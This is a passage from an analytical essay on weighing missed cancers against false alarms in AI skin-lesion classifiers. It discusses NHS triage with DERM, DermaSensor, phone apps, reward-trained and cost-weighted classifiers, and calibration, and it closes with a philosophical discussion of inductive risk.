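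Astra's lead depends on what the clinic does about BCC. The table applies the action costs to the 30 melanomas, assuming that the clinic discharges patients with a benign label and urgently refers those with any cancer or precancer label other than BCC. It gives ranges because the published counts do not specify every incorrect label.

| What follows a BCC label | Harm with Astra's names | Harm with Inception's names |
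|---|---|---|
| Urgent referral | 30 to 240 | 420 |
| Routine referral, three extra months | 86 to 296 | 420 to 432 |
| Routine referral, an extra year | 240 to 450 | 420 to 465 |
| Treatment without a biopsy | 450 to 660 | 420 to 510 |

Astra does better in the first two rows and probably in the third. It probably does worse in the last row, because its 14 mislabelled melanomas count as misses there.

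False alarms narrow the gap in the first two rows but don't close it. Astra correctly named only 29 of the 100 benign lesions, so at most 71 were false alarms. It labelled 75 lesions as BCC, of which 25 were BCCs and 14 were melanomas. At most 23 of the other 36 were SCCs or actinic keratoses, so at least 13 were basal-cell false alarms. If all 71 were false alarms and Inception had none, Astra would still be ahead by at least 73 with urgent referral, where each false alarm counts for 1.5, and by at least 24 with a three-month wait, where a basal-cell false alarm counts for only 1. These sums leave out errors on SCC and actinic keratosis, which could matter.

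Claude Fable 5.1 gave the label actinic keratosis 53 times, and only 12 of these were right. If a service put keratoses at the back of the queue, Fable's errors would be harmful in the same way that Astra's are when the BCC queue is slow.

Converting diagnoses into actions puts Inception at one disadvantage, because it ignores the probabilities Inception outputs. A clinic could use them to flag every lesion whose melanoma probability is above a set threshold, which would catch more melanomas but raise more false alarms. Lynch also asked the two language models directly whether each lesion could safely go without treatment, biopsy or follow-up. That does not always help. Both models labelled an invasive melanoma on the ear as a seborrhoeic keratosis, and their answers would have led to the patient being discharged, whereas Inception correctly identified the melanoma.

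### Better at sorting than at naming

A much larger study found a similar split between sorting and naming. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that Anriot and colleagues compared 652 physicians with PanDerm, a large AI model for skin images, on 1,117 cases. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept images of uneven quality.

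The version of PanDerm that used only magnified images chose the correct diagnosis from nine options 72.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the average physician and 74.2% for dermatologists with more than ten years' experience. Adding ordinary photographs and patient data lowered PanDerm's accuracy to 66.3%. When separating benign from malignant lesions, the version using only magnified images had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, well above the physicians' 0.65.

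PanDerm's advantage came mostly from specificity, which was 94% for the model and 65% for the physicians. The most experienced dermatologists still had the highest sensitivity. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) explains that clinicians gave up specificity to avoid missing cancers. We would expect this from people who think a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and balanced accuracy may penalise them for it.

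With only two classes, PanDerm's balanced accuracy of 0.82 and specificity of 94% imply a sensitivity of about 70%. Suppose an expert finds 90% of cancers and clears 65% of benign lesions. Among 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers, the expert finds 12 more cancers than PanDerm and raises 273 more false alarms. If a missed melanoma counts 30 times as much as a false alarm, and any other missed cancer 3 times as much, the expert does better only if at least nine of those 12 cancers are melanomas. So even the result for sorting lesions into benign and malignant is hard to judge without knowing which cancers PanDerm and the experts missed.

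Some developers now separate the two tasks. Kozachok, Seregin and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Classification of Dermoscopic Images of Skin Neoplasms with Controllable Sensitivity*, built a system whose first stage decides only whether a lesion is malignant. A second stage then chooses between melanoma, SCC and BCC. A clinic can lower the first stage's threshold to catch more cancers without disturbing the second. (Barata and colleagues went further and trained a classifier on rewards for the management decision itself.)

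The default threshold of 50% treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Kozachok and colleagues suggest 15% for screening, which makes a missed cancer 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Both thresholds are far above the 3.2% that follows from m = 30. The first stage estimates only the probability of any cancer, so lowering its threshold cannot favour melanoma over BCC.

The first stage also did worse on images unlike those used in training. On images similar to the training set, its four versions found 71% to 80% of cancers at the default threshold. On 77 images from a Moscow university, 57 of them malignant, they found only 53% to 67%, and their probabilities were much too low. A clinic that set a threshold based on its views on harm would have missed far more cancers than it intended.

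### DERM

DERM can now decide without a doctor what happens to a patient. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England are due to start using it from autumn 2026, in a three-year programme covering another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts already use it.

DERM's labels reflect a judgement about harm. NICE lists them as melanoma, SCC, BCC, intra-epidermal carcinoma (an SCC still confined to the top layer of skin), actinic keratosis, atypical mole and benign. When features are mixed, DERM chooses the more severe label, which should make a melanoma labelled BCC rarer than a BCC labelled melanoma. The ranking doesn't specify how much likelier the milder disease must be before DERM chooses its label, so it orders the diagnoses by harm without showing how much worse one is than another.

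A wrong cancer label does limited damage in this service because a dermatologist checks every flagged lesion. An on-screen review by the NHS's own staff costs £8.20, compared with £163 for a first visit to a consultant. At £20,000 per QALY, £8.20 equals 0.0004 QALYs. Leaving aside the patient's worry, a missed melanoma does as much harm as nearly 1,500 false alarms that a dermatologist dismisses on screen. A false alarm that leads straight to a clinic visit counts for about 20 times as much as one dismissed on screen.

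The most serious labelling error is calling a cancer "benign". McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, report DERM's results from December 2023 to November 2025 in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*. The table adds the approximate number of misses and their harm. For simplicity, a missed SCC has the same harm score as a missed BCC, 3, which is probably too low for an SCC.

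| Cancer | Cases | Sensitivity | Missed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including in situ | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 | 1,770 |
| SCC | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 | 132 |
| BCC | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 | 342 |

Melanomas are just over a quarter of the missed cancers but account for nearly four-fifths of the harm. That share may overstate the harm, because sensitivity was higher for invasive melanoma (98.1%) than the pooled figure of 97.7%. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, about 1,000 of the melanomas were invasive, so roughly 20 of the 59 missed melanomas were invasive and 40 were in situ.

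A dermatologist checked every lesion in this study, so DERM's misses did not automatically become missed diagnoses for patients. But when nobody biopsied a lesion, the dermatologist's opinion that it was benign became the reference answer, so a melanoma that both DERM and the dermatologist took for a mole counts as a correct discharge. More than a fifth of the lesions had no reference answer. The true sensitivities are probably somewhat lower than the reported ones.

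Stanciuc repeats the company's claim that DERM "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This is the negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled benign that are free of cancer. It is less impressive than it sounds because most referred lesions are harmless. In the data of McLauchlan and colleagues, a program that discharged everyone would be right about melanoma 97.9% of the time, against 99.9% for DERM. A 2024 white paper by Edge Health, written for an NHS programme, offers a better comparison. At similar rates of disease, dermatologists seeing patients in person were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma, and DERM was right 99.8% of the time.

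The company estimates that the South East programme will free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each one represents a patient with one lesion that DERM discharges, a negative predictive value of 99.5% means 135 overlooked cancers a year, and a value of 99.9% for melanoma means about 27 of them are melanomas. On the earlier middle estimates, patients lose about 19 QALYs from those misses, while avoiding 27,000 clinic visits saves about 270. Even at 7 QALYs per missed melanoma, the highest estimate, the savings exceed the losses. But the published interval allows for twice as many missed melanomas, and if each of those also loses 7 QALYs, the losses exceed the savings.

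That comparison favours DERM because it assumes that discharged patients stay away. Lay members of the committee told NICE that people might distrust the result and go back to their family doctor. Clinical experts also pointed out that many would only move to a routine dermatology clinic, for instance to have an inflamed patch treated. This saves fewer appointments than discharge but makes a miss less dangerous. A melanoma that DERM labels benign has a cost of 4 to 15 if a dermatologist sees it in the routine clinic, compared with 30 if the patient goes home.

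NICE's committee agreed that detecting cancers was as important as recognising lesions that are not cancer. It probably didn't mean this as an exact formula, but if we treated it as one, a percentage point of sensitivity would be worth a percentage point of specificity. With cancer in 6% of urgent referrals, each missed cancer would then count as much as about 16 false alarms, whether it was a melanoma or a basal-cell carcinoma.

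The case for having a dermatologist check DERM's benign labels depends heavily on melanoma's weight. NICE's advisers estimated that this second reading could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. At two hospital trusts, however, the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Take 1,000 urgent referrals, with 60 cancers and the 42% specificity assumed in the company's economic model:

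- DERM labels about 400 lesions benign, and reading them again at £17 each costs about £6,800.
- Overturning 40% creates about 160 clinic visits, which cost about £26,000.
- The readers find 1.8 more cancers, of which perhaps 0.36 are melanomas.

The total of nearly £33,000 is equivalent to 1.6 QALYs, so the second reading is worth the money only if missing a melanoma loses more than about 4.4 QALYs. That is seven times the middle estimate but within the range. If readers could settle many of the overturned cases without a visit, that threshold would be much lower.

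For now, NICE requires a second reading only for people with black or brown skin, on whom there is little data. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists workload, waiting times, costs and accuracy on darker skin as the essential evidence. The plan also calls for results by type of lesion, but its minimum standards don't include a required sensitivity for melanoma or any other cancer. An evaluation published by NIHR ARC KSS, a health-research partnership in south-east England, found only limited data on the impact of missed cancers.

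### DermaSensor

DermaSensor, the handheld device for American family doctors, doesn't name a diagnosis. It returns "Investigate Further" for both a melanoma and a BCC, and the doctor has to decide how quickly to act. A basal-cell false alarm therefore isn't a separate error, and specificity can't be broken down by cancer type.

Sensitivity can be weighted by diagnosis. In the main trial, the device found 96% of the melanomas, BCCs and SCCs combined, missing five melanomas and four other cancers. If each melanoma counts as 30 and each of the others as 3, sensitivity drops to 88%, and the five missed melanomas account for 93% of the harm from missed cancers.

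The next step matters here as well, because the device's negative result is "Monitor". A doctor who takes that literally will look at the lesion again. If every patient came back after three months and the doctor then recognised the melanoma, the five misses would count for about 20 in total instead of 150. If the doctor treats "Monitor" as an all-clear, they count for 150, even though the device's sensitivity is the same.

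### Phone apps

No dermatologist reviews a phone app's result, so the user reads it and decides whether to see a doctor. Murad Alam of Northwestern University led a test of ten such apps, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in December 2026. The researchers used two photographs from each of 193 patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

Гоменюк (2026) summarises the apps' results for the Russian science site N+1 in *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*. Sensitivity for cancers and precancers together ranged from 42.2% to 96.4%, and specificity from 0% to about 80%. Two apps reached a sensitivity of 90%, but neither also had high specificity.

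Sensitivity for melanoma alone ranged from 0% to 100%. The app that found no melanomas could harm someone who would have seen a doctor but stays home because of the result. Two apps found every melanoma, but their specificity was at most 15%, so they flagged at least 85% of the other lesions.

People at home photograph all sorts of harmless marks. If one photographed mark in 1,000 is a melanoma, an app with these figures raises about 850 false alarms for each melanoma it finds. Even the highest earlier estimate, at which a missed melanoma is as bad as 700 clinic visits, would not justify sending all those people to a dermatologist. For a person with a worrying mark, using such an app is little different from showing every mark to a doctor.

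## What happened when classifiers were given unequal costs?

The calculations so far have applied costs to classifiers built without them. Developers can also use costs earlier, to train a classifier to avoid high-cost errors or to choose between finished classifiers. Barata and colleagues' 2023 experiment is still the fullest. Its classifiers are now old, but it compared using costs in training with simply changing the threshold, and dermatologists supplied the values for both.

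### A reward table for diagnoses

Barata and colleagues began by training an ordinary image classifier on 10,015 magnified images to choose between melanoma, BCC, actinic keratosis and four harmless conditions. They gave rare diagnoses more weight so that moles would not dominate the training. On 1,511 new images, the classifier identified only 61.4% of the melanomas, which they considered too few for clinical use.

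The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a small second network on top of the first. In this method, a program tries actions, receives points for the results and learns which actions earn the most. Three dermatologists on the team had agreed on the points beforehand. The reward table is laid out like a confusion matrix, with points for right and wrong answers that depend on the type of cancer. MedUni Vienna's announcement, *Skin cancer diagnosis reinforcement learning for improved performance of artificial intelligence explored*, describes the rewards as plus or minus points that reflect the impact of a diagnosis and of the decisions that follow from it.

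The second network receives the first one's seven probabilities and the visual features behind them, and estimates how many points each of the seven answers would earn. In Q-learning, these estimates are called Q-values. During training, the network usually gives the answer with the highest Q-value, but sometimes it tries a random one so that it also learns what the alternatives would earn. It then receives the points from the table, stores the result in a memory of 10,000 past answers and adjusts its estimates to fit the stored results.

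Suppose, with invented points, that a correctly named melanoma earns 5 and a melanoma called a mole loses 5, while a correctly named mole earns 1 and a mole called melanoma loses 1. For a lesion with a 20% chance of being melanoma and an 80% chance of being a mole, the average points are

"melanoma": 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

"mole": 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

so a well-trained network answers "melanoma". These are the sums from the cost matrix with the signs reversed. An answer has no effect on which image comes next, so there is no long-term strategy to learn. Q-learning here estimates from experience what anyone with accurate probabilities could calculate directly from the table.

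### The price of 31 more melanomas

Reward training raised melanoma sensitivity from 61.4% to 79.5% and BCC sensitivity from 79.6% to 87.1%. Total errors also rose. The counts below follow from the published percentages and totals.

| On 1,511 test images | Ordinary training | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas correctly named (of 171) | 105 | 136 |
| BCCs correctly named (of 93) | 74 | 81 |
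| Errors on the other 1,247 lesions | 213 | 286 |
| All errors | 298 | 333 |
| Accuracy | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| Average over the seven diagnoses | 77.8% | 79.2% |

Whether the rewards helped depends on the metric. Accuracy fell by more than two points, but balanced accuracy, which averages over diagnoses, rose slightly because gains on two small classes outweighed losses of about three points on each of the other five.

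The test set makes 73 extra errors look small beside the 31 more melanomas and 7 more BCCs caught, partly because 11% of its lesions were melanomas. In the invented clinic with 20 melanomas, 80 BCCs and 900 benign lesions, the same changes in error rates would mean about 3.6 more melanomas caught, 6 more BCCs caught and 53 more errors on benign lesions. If all 53 are false alarms, the gain at m = 30 and b = 3 is about 127, still more than twice the loss of 53.

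Both sides of this sum are rough. A melanoma that the first classifier called BCC was never really missed, although the team found that most of the improvement came from melanomas it had called moles. A harmless keratosis that was first called a mole and is now called melanoma counts as an error both times, so the 73 do not include that new false alarm.

Catching more melanomas took few extra flags largely because the starting point was poor. An ordinary classifier gives the most probable answer, so it labels a lesion "mole" if the chance of a mole is 55% and the chance of melanoma is 45%. Melanomas like that can be caught with few extra flags, but the number needed then climbs quickly. In PROVE-AI, the New York study, it rose from 6 extra flags per extra melanoma to 61.

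The exact points in the table seem to have mattered little. When Barata and colleagues altered them, the results changed only slightly or got worse. That is reassuring if the three dermatologists chose slightly wrong values, but it also suggests that a clinic could not make fine adjustments to a classifier's behavior by changing such a table.

The team reports that reward training made the classifier less overconfident. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits when all the probability is on one diagnosis and 2.8 bits when it is spread evenly over seven. The median entropy for wrong answers rose from 1.13 to 1.81 bits. The median for all answers rose more, from 0.30 to 1.46 bits, so the gap between the two medians shrank from 0.83 to 0.35 bits. By this crude comparison, high entropy is a weaker sign of a wrong answer after reward training than before.

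At least one successor, *gPSRM* (2024), applies Q-learning to skin images with rewards designed from the data instead of by human judgement. It reports that overall accuracy rose from 88.2% to 91.4%, a measure on which the dermatologists' reward table would have counted as a decline.

### Eighty-nine dermatologists

Barata and colleagues also tested whether the retrained classifier helps doctors. They recruited 89 dermatologists online, who diagnosed images in batches of ten and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, excise or locally treat each lesion. The dermatologists answered first alone, then again after seeing the probabilities from one of the two classifiers.

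| Share correct | Alone | With ordinary classifier | With reward-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, all lesions | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Diagnosis, melanoma | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Management, melanoma | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

MedUni Vienna credits reinforcement learning with a 12% rise in correct diagnoses. A second look and an ordinary classifier had already produced more than half of that rise, so the fairer comparison is between the last two columns. The rewards added about 5 percentage points over all lesions and about 14 for melanoma.

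I would expect the benefit to be smaller in practice, and the reason is the mix of images.

Each batch of ten lesions held two melanomas, one BCC and one actinic keratosis, so 40% were cancers or precancers. Among urgent NHS referrals, only 6% are cancers. A tool that makes doctors more likely to answer "melanoma" will do better on such a batch than in a clinic where most lesions are harmless moles. The management score also gives the same weight to removing a harmless mole as to dismissing a melanoma.

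### Rewards against thresholds

The most useful part of the experiment compares reward training with a much simpler method. Ten skin-cancer experts gave the team a reward table and a set of probability thresholds for three situations. The team used the rewards to train new networks and applied the thresholds to the original classifier. A "naive" version acted on the original classifier's most probable answer.

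In the first situation, the only choices were to excise or dismiss. The naive version excised 78.2% of the 307 cancers and precancers, compared with 88.9% using thresholds and 88.0% using rewards. For melanoma alone, the figures were 68.4%, 85.4% and 82.5%, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. A threshold can only move a classifier to a different operating point, and both methods did that here, accepting more false alarms in order to catch more cancers.

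The second situation added local treatment, which suits actinic keratosis but not melanoma. The threshold version checked the probability of melanoma first, then of any malignancy, then of BCC and keratosis separately. It mismanaged 5.2% of the 307 malignant lesions, compared with 13.4% for the reward version and 21.8% for the naive version.

In numbers of lesions, that is 16, 41 and 67. The 25-lesion difference between thresholds and rewards does not show which is better, because thresholds that catch more cancers usually send more harmless lesions to surgery too. If every false alarm leads to an excision, the middle estimates of harm put m at 15 and b at 0.75. Catching 25 more melanomas would then justify up to 375 needless excisions, but 25 more BCCs would justify only about 19.

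Rewards worked best in the third situation, which involved monitoring 524 high-risk patients with many moles. These patients had 7,375 lesions, of which 55 were melanomas, all in situ or less than 0.8 millimetres deep. The classifier could recommend dismissing, monitoring or excising each lesion.

| Method | Melanomas removed (of 55) | Patients who lose more than three benign lesions (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
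| Naive | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Rewards | 34 | 23 |

The reward version improved on the trade-off available from lowering thresholds. It removed more melanomas than the lowest thresholds did, while about a quarter as many patients had more than three harmless lesions removed. It would have monitored another 11 melanomas and dismissed 10. It would also have monitored 3,045 benign lesions, nearly six per patient, though that is a modest burden for people who already have their moles photographed regularly.

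Catching the extra melanomas matters less than usual because they are at such an early stage. On the earlier figures, missing a melanoma in situ adds about 1% to the risk of death, which is as bad as three or four needless excisions rather than 15.

### What retraining adds

The third result is the best evidence for retraining, but the comparison was uneven. The reward version learned from patients at the same Viennese clinics, though the team always tested it on patients it had not seen. The original classifier had learned from a different collection, and the thresholds used its probabilities unchanged.

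For the reward version, the team also divided each lesion's features by their average over all of that patient's lesions, so a mole stands out if it differs from the patient's others. This helps in someone with 40 odd-looking moles, where a threshold applied to one lesion at a time may flag all of them or none. But a developer could give an ordinary classifier the same comparison and then set a threshold, so the gain may come more from the comparison than from the rewards.

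Applying the experts' reward tables directly to the original classifier's probabilities would have been a useful further comparison. A reward table implies a threshold, which may differ from the threshold the same expert gives when asked for one. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from the experts' answers rather than the training.

When the only decision is whether to refer a patient, retraining seems to add little. A clinic can change a threshold in minutes, but changing the reward table means retraining the network, which Barata and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback. They suggest reinforcement learning as one option for complicated situations, though not necessarily the best one. Their rewards and thresholds came from doctors, with no input from patients.

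### Costs in the training loss

A simpler way to train with costs is to change the loss, a number that grows as the probability given to the right answer shrinks. Nearly all classifiers learn by reducing this number. Multiplying the loss by 20 for every malignant image gives those images much more influence on what the classifier learns.

Pereira and Cordeiro (2026), in *Risk-Aware Robust Learning*, tested this on 10,015 small skin images, with melanoma, BCC and actinic keratosis merged into one malignant class. They were mainly interested in wrong labels, so they also trained on copies of the data with 20% or 40% of the labels flipped at random. They compared ordinary training with several methods designed to resist such errors. Co-teaching trains two networks, and each selects images that seem correctly labelled to train the other. UNICON selects equal numbers of images from each class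 and treats images with doubtful labels as unlabelled.

The study scored every method twice, first counting a miss as equal to a false alarm and then counting it as 20 times as bad. It describes 20 as a representative value for serious diseases, since the literature has no agreed ratio. The table gives results for methods trained on correct labels, with average costs recalculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

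| Method | Missed (of 392) | False alarms (of 1,613) | Cost per lesion, miss = 1 | Cost per lesion, miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 114 | 204 | 0.16 | 1.24 |
| Ordinary, weighted loss | 58 | 390 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Co-teaching | 96 | 248 | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| Co-teaching, weighted loss | 82 | 289 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| UNICON, weighted loss | 9 | 777 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 1,613 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

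Ordinary training ranks first when a miss and a false alarm count equally, but last among the trained classifiers when a miss counts 20 times as much. UNICON with the weighted loss moves from last among them to first, overtaking ordinary training once a miss counts more than about 5.5 times as much as a false alarm.

The last row, which is not in the study, shows a program that flags every lesion. At 20 to 1, it does better than ordinary training, Co-teaching, and Co-teaching with the weighted loss. Because a fifth of the test lesions were malignant and the penalty for missing a cancer is so high, a classifier has to be good to do better than flagging everything.

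The weighted loss did not make the classifiers better at telling malignant from benign. With correct labels, AUC was 0.897 for ordinary training and 0.890 with the weighted loss. The weighting moved the operating point, which a lower threshold on the ordinary classifier would also have done without retraining. Pereira and Cordeiro did not compare the weighted loss with a lower threshold.

The weighting often made results worse when some training labels were wrong. At 20% noise, it cut the AUC of ordinary training from 0.798 to 0.724. This may be because more than half of the images that counted 20 times were actually benign. The training set had 5,641 benign and 1,366 malignant images, so flipping a fifth of the labels leaves about 1,090 malignant images correctly labelled and mislabels about 1,130 benign ones as malignant. Real labels are not wrong at random like this, but pathologists do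 disagree about early melanoma, and a heavy weight on melanoma multiplies the effect of their disagreements.

A cost-weighted score can also improve when a classifier gets worse. When Pereira and Cordeiro flipped 40% of the labels, the ordinary classifier began to flag most lesions. Its misses fell from 114 to 59 and its false alarms rose from 204 to 910. With a miss counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, its average cost fell from 1.24 to 1.04, even though its AUC had dropped to 0.688. They recommend checking misses and false alarms separately as well as the total cost.

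UNICON and a related method, DivideMix, have identical results to three decimal places on the correctly labelled skin images, with and without the weighted loss. That could be a copying error, so the exact size of UNICON's lead is uncertain. The reversal does not depend on that lead, because ordinary training with the weighted loss also overtakes every unweighted method.

### Costs from a ranking of diseases

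Merging the cancers avoids the question of how much worse melanoma is than BCC. In *CS-AF*, Zhuang, Chen and Chang (2020) tried to answer it by setting a cost for every possible confusion between eight diagnoses. They ranked the diagnoses from most to least severe, based on the medical literature: melanoma, squamous-cell carcinoma, BCC, mole, actinic keratosis, dermatofibroma, blood-vessel growth and benign keratosis. A correct answer costs the diagnosis's rank, from 1 for melanoma to 8 for benign keratosis. For an error, they divided the rank of the predicted diagnosis by the rank of the true one, squared the result, and rescaled all the error costs to run from 16 to 200.

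A melanoma called a benign keratosis has a raw cost of (8 ÷ 1)² = 64, which becomes 200. A melanoma called a mole has a raw cost of (4 ÷ 1)² = 16, which becomes about 62. Both patients go home with a melanoma, so the harm is the same. After subtracting the cost of a correct answer, a missed melanoma counts for about 5 false alarms when the alternative is a mole and about 25 when it is a benign keratosis. The ranking also places moles above actinic keratosis, although only actinic keratosis is a precancer. Zhuang and colleagues describe the ordering as heuristic and invite others to supply their own matrix.

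They also built a reversed matrix, in which benign keratosis is the most serious condition and melanoma the least. It is useful only as a control. If the costs influence the system's predictions, the two matrices should shift them in opposite directions.

The system combines up to 96 classifiers in a weighted vote. Half of each classifier's weight comes from its past errors, multiplied by the cost matrix, and half from its confidence about the current image. The costs therefore affect how much each classifier counts, but the system still picks the diagnosis with the highest combined score. If the vote gives a lesion 40% melanoma and 60% mole, the system calls it a mole under either matrix.

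Even so, the matrices had the expected effect on images from ISIC's 2019 collection. The version with the cancer-first matrix had higher sensitivity for the three cancers and lower sensitivity for the other conditions. Each version had the lowest total cost under its own matrix. The version with the reversed matrix, which was designed to treat melanoma as the least important diagnosis, had the highest accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

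The makeup of the test set probably explains this. Zhuang and colleagues gave each of the eight diagnoses about 500 test images, so five-eighths of the images were not cancers. They added rotated and mirrored copies to reach 500 for the rare conditions. The whole collection has only 239 photographs of dermatofibromas, and 15% of them went into the test set, so the 500 dermatofibroma test images came from about 36 photographs.

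Developers are still drawn to ranking diseases by severity. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) proposes a loss that combines a cost matrix with the distance between the true and predicted grades. This suits a disease with grades, where confusing adjacent grades is a smaller mistake than confusing the lowest with the highest. Skin lesions don't form such a scale. A mole and a melanoma can look alike but differ greatly in danger, and the distance between a mole and a keratosis hardly matters to a patient who needs no treatment for either.

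### Costs of finding the diagnosis

Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Pandora's Regret*, based their costs on the price of diagnostic work rather than on harm. They put the work-up for a suspected melanoma at $383.77, for a biopsy and laboratory tests, and the work-up for a benign condition at $75.15, for a visit to a specialist. In their model, a doctor tests for one condition after another until finding the true one, and a good classifier keeps the total bill low.

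They ranked nearly 600 image models by this cost on the same skin images that Pereira and Cordeiro used, now with seven diagnoses, and compared that ranking with the rankings from the usual metrics. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.77 for accuracy, 0.74 for macro F1, and 0.84 for log loss, which depends on the probability given to the true diagnosis. It was 0.86 for the team's own score. If we ignore ties, a tau of 0.77 means that accuracy ranks the higher-cost model first in about 11% of pairs. The ranking does change, but much less than in the reversal at 20 to 1.

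These costs push the melanoma test later, even though missing a melanoma does more harm than missing a benign lesion. The cheapest order is to test first for the condition with the highest probability per dollar. Since a melanoma work-up costs five times as much as a benign one, a lesion that is either melanoma or benign gets the melanoma test first only if the chance of melanoma is above 84%. This order does no harm in the model, where the search always continues to the right answer, but in a triage service a "benign" result ends the search, so a melanoma could be missed.

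*Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, a paper on medical devices in general, makes the related criticism that weighted metrics do not systematically define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as the international standard for device makers requires. This criticism applies to all the costs in these experiments, which came from expert opinion, a ranking of diseases, a representative value or a price list.

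### Deciding afterwards, or not deciding

EC-SelectiveNet, a 2021 system from a group at the University of Dundee, leaves costs out of training and applies them when the classifier makes a decision. It can also abstain. *Deep learning based medical image analysis methods*, a thesis that presents the system, criticizes most classifiers that can abstain for treating all errors as equally costly.

The rule compares the expected cost of leaving the lesion alone, the expected cost of flagging it, and the fixed cost of abstaining, and picks the lowest. If a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and an abstention 0.3, leaving the lesion alone has a lower expected cost than abstaining only when the chance of cancer is below 3%, and flagging it has a lower expected cost than abstaining only when the chance is above 70%. The system abstains in between.

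The researchers set the cost of a missed cancer at 1, 10 and 50, and considered 10 reasonable after talking to dermatologists. They trained on images of melanomas, basal-cell carcinomas and moles from the ISIC 2019 collection, treating the two cancers as one class, and tested on 4,972 other images of the same kinds. They compared their method with SelectiveNet, an older system that learns during training which images to decline to classify, without considering costs.

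With equal costs, SelectiveNet did very slightly better than EC-SelectiveNet. With unequal costs, EC-SelectiveNet's average cost was about 0.1 lower per image whenever more than about a fifth of the images were left unclassified. At a miss cost of 10, that is equivalent to one fewer missed cancer per 100 images classified. Which method did better therefore depended on the cost ratio, as it did with the weighted loss.

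Abstaining is worth less in triage than these figures suggest, because the average leaves out the images the classifier refuses to label. Those patients still need attention, usually from a doctor, just as flagged patients do. Abstaining helps if it leads to something cheaper than a referral, such as a better photograph or an £8.20 on-screen review.

Deciding by expected cost lets each clinic choose its own cost ratio, but it needs accurate probabilities. McKenna and Carse (2024), in *Calibrating Where It Matters*, noted that developers rarely know a clinic's costs but do know that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The decision threshold must therefore be below 50%, so they focused on calibration in that range.

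McKenna and Carse adapted temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's raw scores by a single number to make all its probabilities more or less extreme. Developers normally choose the number that best fits a whole set of held-out images, but McKenna and Carse used only the images with a cancer probability below 50%. For one classifier, the average error of the probabilities in that range was 2.6 percentage points without correction, 0.8 with the standard method and 0.6 with theirs. Above 50%, where errors do not change the decision, the average error was 2.9 points with their method and 1.4 with the standard one. For a second classifier, the improvement was tiny.

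An error of 0.6 points is tolerable. If a lesion scored at 3.2% has a 3.8% chance of being cancer, a clinic that chose an m of 30 is acting as if m were about 25. But McKenna and Carse tested on images from the same collection they had trained on. On the Moscow images that Kozachok and colleagues used, the average error was between 27 and 39 points, up from 2 on public images. Some of that increase probably reflects the high share of cancers in the Moscow set, and Elkan's correction could remove that part. But the classifiers also ranked the Moscow lesions less accurately, with AUC falling from at least 0.952 to between 0.797 and 0.893, and changing the threshold or temperature can't fix that.

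## Who should set the ratio, and can it be measured?

Patients supplied none of the error weights in those experiments. That is a problem because m depends partly on a judgement about how much inconvenience, worry and scarring people should accept to avoid a rare disaster. Dermatologists have expertise in medical facts, such as the share of missed melanomas that spread, but no special authority over that judgement.

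### When is there enough evidence to call a lesion harmless?

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a hypothesis that is false or rejecting one that is true. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

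The same is true of the hypothesis "this lesion is harmless." Given the same picture, a classifier should accept that hypothesis only if its probability is at least 96.8% when m = 30, or at least 83.3% when m = 5.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. For example, a 4% chance of melanoma may justify a small biopsy on the back, but not the removal of half an eyelid.

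In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas made Jeffrey's position harder to hold by arguing that judgements about harm also enter earlier, when scientists describe their evidence. One of her examples is a set of rat-liver slides from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Pathologists who examined the same slides years apart disagreed about which ones showed cancer. The consequences of a mistake give whoever classifies a borderline slide a reason to lean one way or the other.

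A skin pathologist who can't decide between an odd mole and a melanoma in situ faces the same choice, and may write "melanoma" because that seems the safer error. A classifier trained on such labels estimates the chance that a cautious pathologist would say melanoma. If a third of the melanoma labels were cautious ones, a score of 4% would mean a 2.7% chance of a melanoma that the pathologist was sure about. A clinic that applied the 3.2% threshold to that score would count the caution twice, once in the labels and once in the threshold.

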